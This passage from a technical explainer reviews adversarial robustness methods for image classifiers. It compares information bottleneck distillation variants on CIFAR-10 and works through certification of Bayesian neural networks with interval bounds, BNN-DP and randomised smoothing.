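Information bottleneck distillation (IBD), which Kuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the bottleneck principle more loosely. A large, adversarially trained teacher network guides a smaller student. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities, which takes the place of keeping information about the label. It also learns to match the teacher's internal features on attacked images, which takes the place of compression:

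loss = (1 − α) · label loss on clean images + α · label loss on attacked images + β · difference in features

Learned attention weights determine which teacher layers each student layer matches. No term in the loss measures how much information the student keeps about the image, so success with this loss is weak evidence on whether limiting that information, I(X;Z), helps.

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, from July 2026, adds a second teacher trained only on clean images. In "double distillation" this teacher supplies the target probabilities for clean images, and in "joint distillation" it supplies features as well. The paper compares both with IBD and several other methods on CIFAR-10:

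| Method | Bottleneck idea | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | No | 83.40% | 47.76% |
| TRADES | No | 83.51% | 49.75% |
| HBaR | Yes | 85.07% | 49.75% |
| InfoAT | Yes | 83.99% | 49.78% |
| RSLAD | No | 83.40% | 51.49% |
| IBD | Yes | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| Double distillation | Yes | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint distillation | Yes | 84.02% | 51.89% |

InfoAT also brings the bottleneck principle into adversarial training. InfoAT and HBaR both beat PGD training by about two points, but neither beats TRADES by more than 0.03 points under AutoAttack. However, HBaR's clean accuracy is 1.56 points higher than that of TRADES.

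The distilled networks do better, mostly because they have a robust teacher. RSLAD, which also distils from a robust teacher but has no bottleneck, is only 0.29 points behind IBD. That gap is the comparison's closest estimate of the bottleneck's contribution, although the two methods differ in other ways. In one set of experiments, removing IBD's attention module raised its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.12 points.

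The second teacher raises clean accuracy by about 0.4 points. Under AutoAttack, joint distillation leads IBD by 0.11 points, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. Lowering IBD's α from 0.9 to 0.85 gives it 52.07 per cent, higher than joint distillation at any of the three values tested. Training with two teachers takes about one and a half times as long. By comparison, increasing the IBD student from 11 to 21 million parameters raises its AutoAttack accuracy by 1.74 points.

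All these networks score around 20 points below the best model on RobustBench, which is much larger and was trained on 500 million images. None of these experiments adds a compression term to such a model. The small gains may not carry over to it, because a penalty that discards unreliable features might matter less when the training data already reveal which features are unreliable.

### Two things to prove about a BNN

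For an ordinary network, the claim to prove is that every permitted version of an image gets the correct label. A BNN is a whole distribution of networks, so the claim can take two forms. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defines both, for a set T of permitted inputs and a set S of safe outputs:

- Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives a safe output for every input in T.
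- Decision robustness holds if the BNN's final decision, which takes the whole posterior into account, is safe for every input in T.

The earlier example with two coordinates shows that the decision can be robust even when the probabilistic robustness is zero. Half the posterior is on the network with score x₁ + 3x₂ and half on the one with score x₁ − 3x₂, and the attacker can move x₂ by 0.1 from the input (0.2, 0). The attacker can fool either network on its own, so the probabilistic robustness is zero. But when x₂ is 0.1, the two networks give class A probabilities of 0.62 and 0.48. The average is 0.55, so the prediction is still correct, and no other permitted change lowers the average further.

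The reverse can also happen. Suppose 60 per cent of the networks always give the correct label, but with a probability of only 0.55, while one change to the image pushes the other 40 per cent down to 0.01. The probabilistic robustness is 0.6, but the average probability of the correct label falls to 0.33 and the BNN gets the image wrong. If a share s of the networks always give the correct label a probability of at least c, the average is at least s · c. With two classes, the BNN's decision is therefore guaranteed to be correct when s · c is above 0.5. For example, 90 per cent of networks at 0.7 or above guarantee an average of at least 0.63.

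### Carrying bounds through inputs and weights

A simple way to prove such a claim is to replace numbers with ranges. Each pixel and each weight can vary between two limits, so the permitted images form one box and a group of similar networks forms another. Interval arithmetic then gives the range of each neuron's output from the ranges of its inputs and weights, one layer at a time.

Take a single neuron with score wx − 0.5, where a positive score means class A. The input is 0.5 and the attacker can change it by 0.1, so x is between 0.4 and 0.6. The posterior for w is normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2. Start with the weights within one standard deviation, from 1.8 to 2.2:

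- The smallest product is 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 and the largest is 2.2 × 0.6 = 1.32.
- After subtracting 0.5, the score is between 0.22 and 0.82.

Every score in this range is positive, so every network in the box classifies every permitted input correctly. The box contains 68.3 per cent of the posterior, so the probabilistic robustness is at least 0.683. Two more boxes, from 1.4 to 1.8 and from 2.2 to 2.6, have minimum scores of 0.06 and 0.38, so they are safe too. Together the three boxes raise the lower bound to 0.997. The exact value is slightly higher, because every weight above 1.25 is safe.

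The same boxes also bound the averaged decision. A logistic function turns their minimum scores of 0.06, 0.22 and 0.38 into probabilities of 0.515, 0.555 and 0.594. Weighting each probability by its box's share of the posterior, counting everything outside the boxes as zero, and summing gives a lower bound of 0.553. This is above one half, so the averaged decision is certified as well.

This method works poorly when there are many weights. If ten weights are independent, a box extending one standard deviation either side of each mean contains only 2 per cent of the posterior. For a neuron with 784 weights, a single box that holds 95 per cent of the posterior must extend about four standard deviations in every direction. Suppose each weight has a standard deviation of 0.05 and every pixel is 0.5. Interval arithmetic has to allow for all the weights reaching their limits at once, which moves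 the score by 78 either way. The score's standard deviation is only 0.7, because independent variations mostly cancel. Certification can therefore fail for an image whose classification no attack could change, and in deeper networks the bounds loosen further with each layer.

*BNN-DP* (2023) avoids some of this by averaging over the weights layer by layer. It treats the signal passing through the network as a random process and breaks the calculation into one smaller problem per layer, a technique known as dynamic programming. In outline, if V_k(z) is the expected final output when the signal after layer k is z, then

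V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k( layer k applied to z ) ]

with the average taken over layer k's weights. The calculation starts at the output and works back to the image, replacing each function with simpler upper and lower bounds. The result concerns the averaged decision.

The evaluation tasks in the 2023 certification paper include MNIST, traffic signs and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A model's certified accuracy at a given radius can never exceed its accuracy under attack at that radius. The ordinary BNNs that Feng and colleagues trained kept only a few per cent accuracy under PGD at the usual attack radii, so even a perfect method could certify no more than that. A BNN would have to learn robustness during training to have useful certificates at these radii.

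One way to do that is to put the certificate in the loss. Adversarial training uses an attack to estimate the worst-case loss, and the estimate is too low whenever the attack misses the worst perturbation. Interval arithmetic instead gives an upper bound on that loss. Training a network to make this bound small gives it a guarantee on its training images, but a loose bound can reduce accuracy. The guarantee comes from the bound, and an ordinary network can be trained with the same kind of loss, so a certified BNN would have to beat a certified ordinary network to show that the posterior helps.

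A certificate for the averaged decision covers only the distribution the designer actually used, which is usually an approximation, and it assumes an exact average over that distribution. In the one-neuron example, the certified average is 0.553. A model that estimates this average from 100 fresh draws could have a sampling error of up to about 0.05, so some predictions might fall on the wrong side of one half. Fixing the set of sampled networks and certifying their average avoids this problem.

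*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses "certificate" in a different sense, to mean a bound on a predictor's average performance on new data. It builds an adversarial loss into the posterior and derives such a bound for the resulting predictor. This addresses a weakness of adversarial training, which may protect the training examples better than new ones. The bound applies only to linear regression.

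### Why noise on the input is easier to certify

Randomness can lead to a proof by another route. Randomised smoothing adds normal noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. Arce and colleagues show that it is a limiting case of their reactive defence, with a single setting of the weights and no prior preference among clean images. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no change with an l2 size below

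R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25 and 84 per cent of the votes, R is about 0.25, half the usual l2 radius on CIFAR-10.

The proof works for any network, because moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The overlap between the old and new clouds limits how many votes can change.

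A VIB classifier adds its noise after the encoder, so the same argument covers only changes to the code. How large a change to the image is safe then depends on the encoder's slope, as in the bound Camuto and colleagues derived for VAEs. The compression penalty does not guarantee a limit on that slope, so a certified VIB classifier would need a separate constraint on the slope throughout the permitted region.
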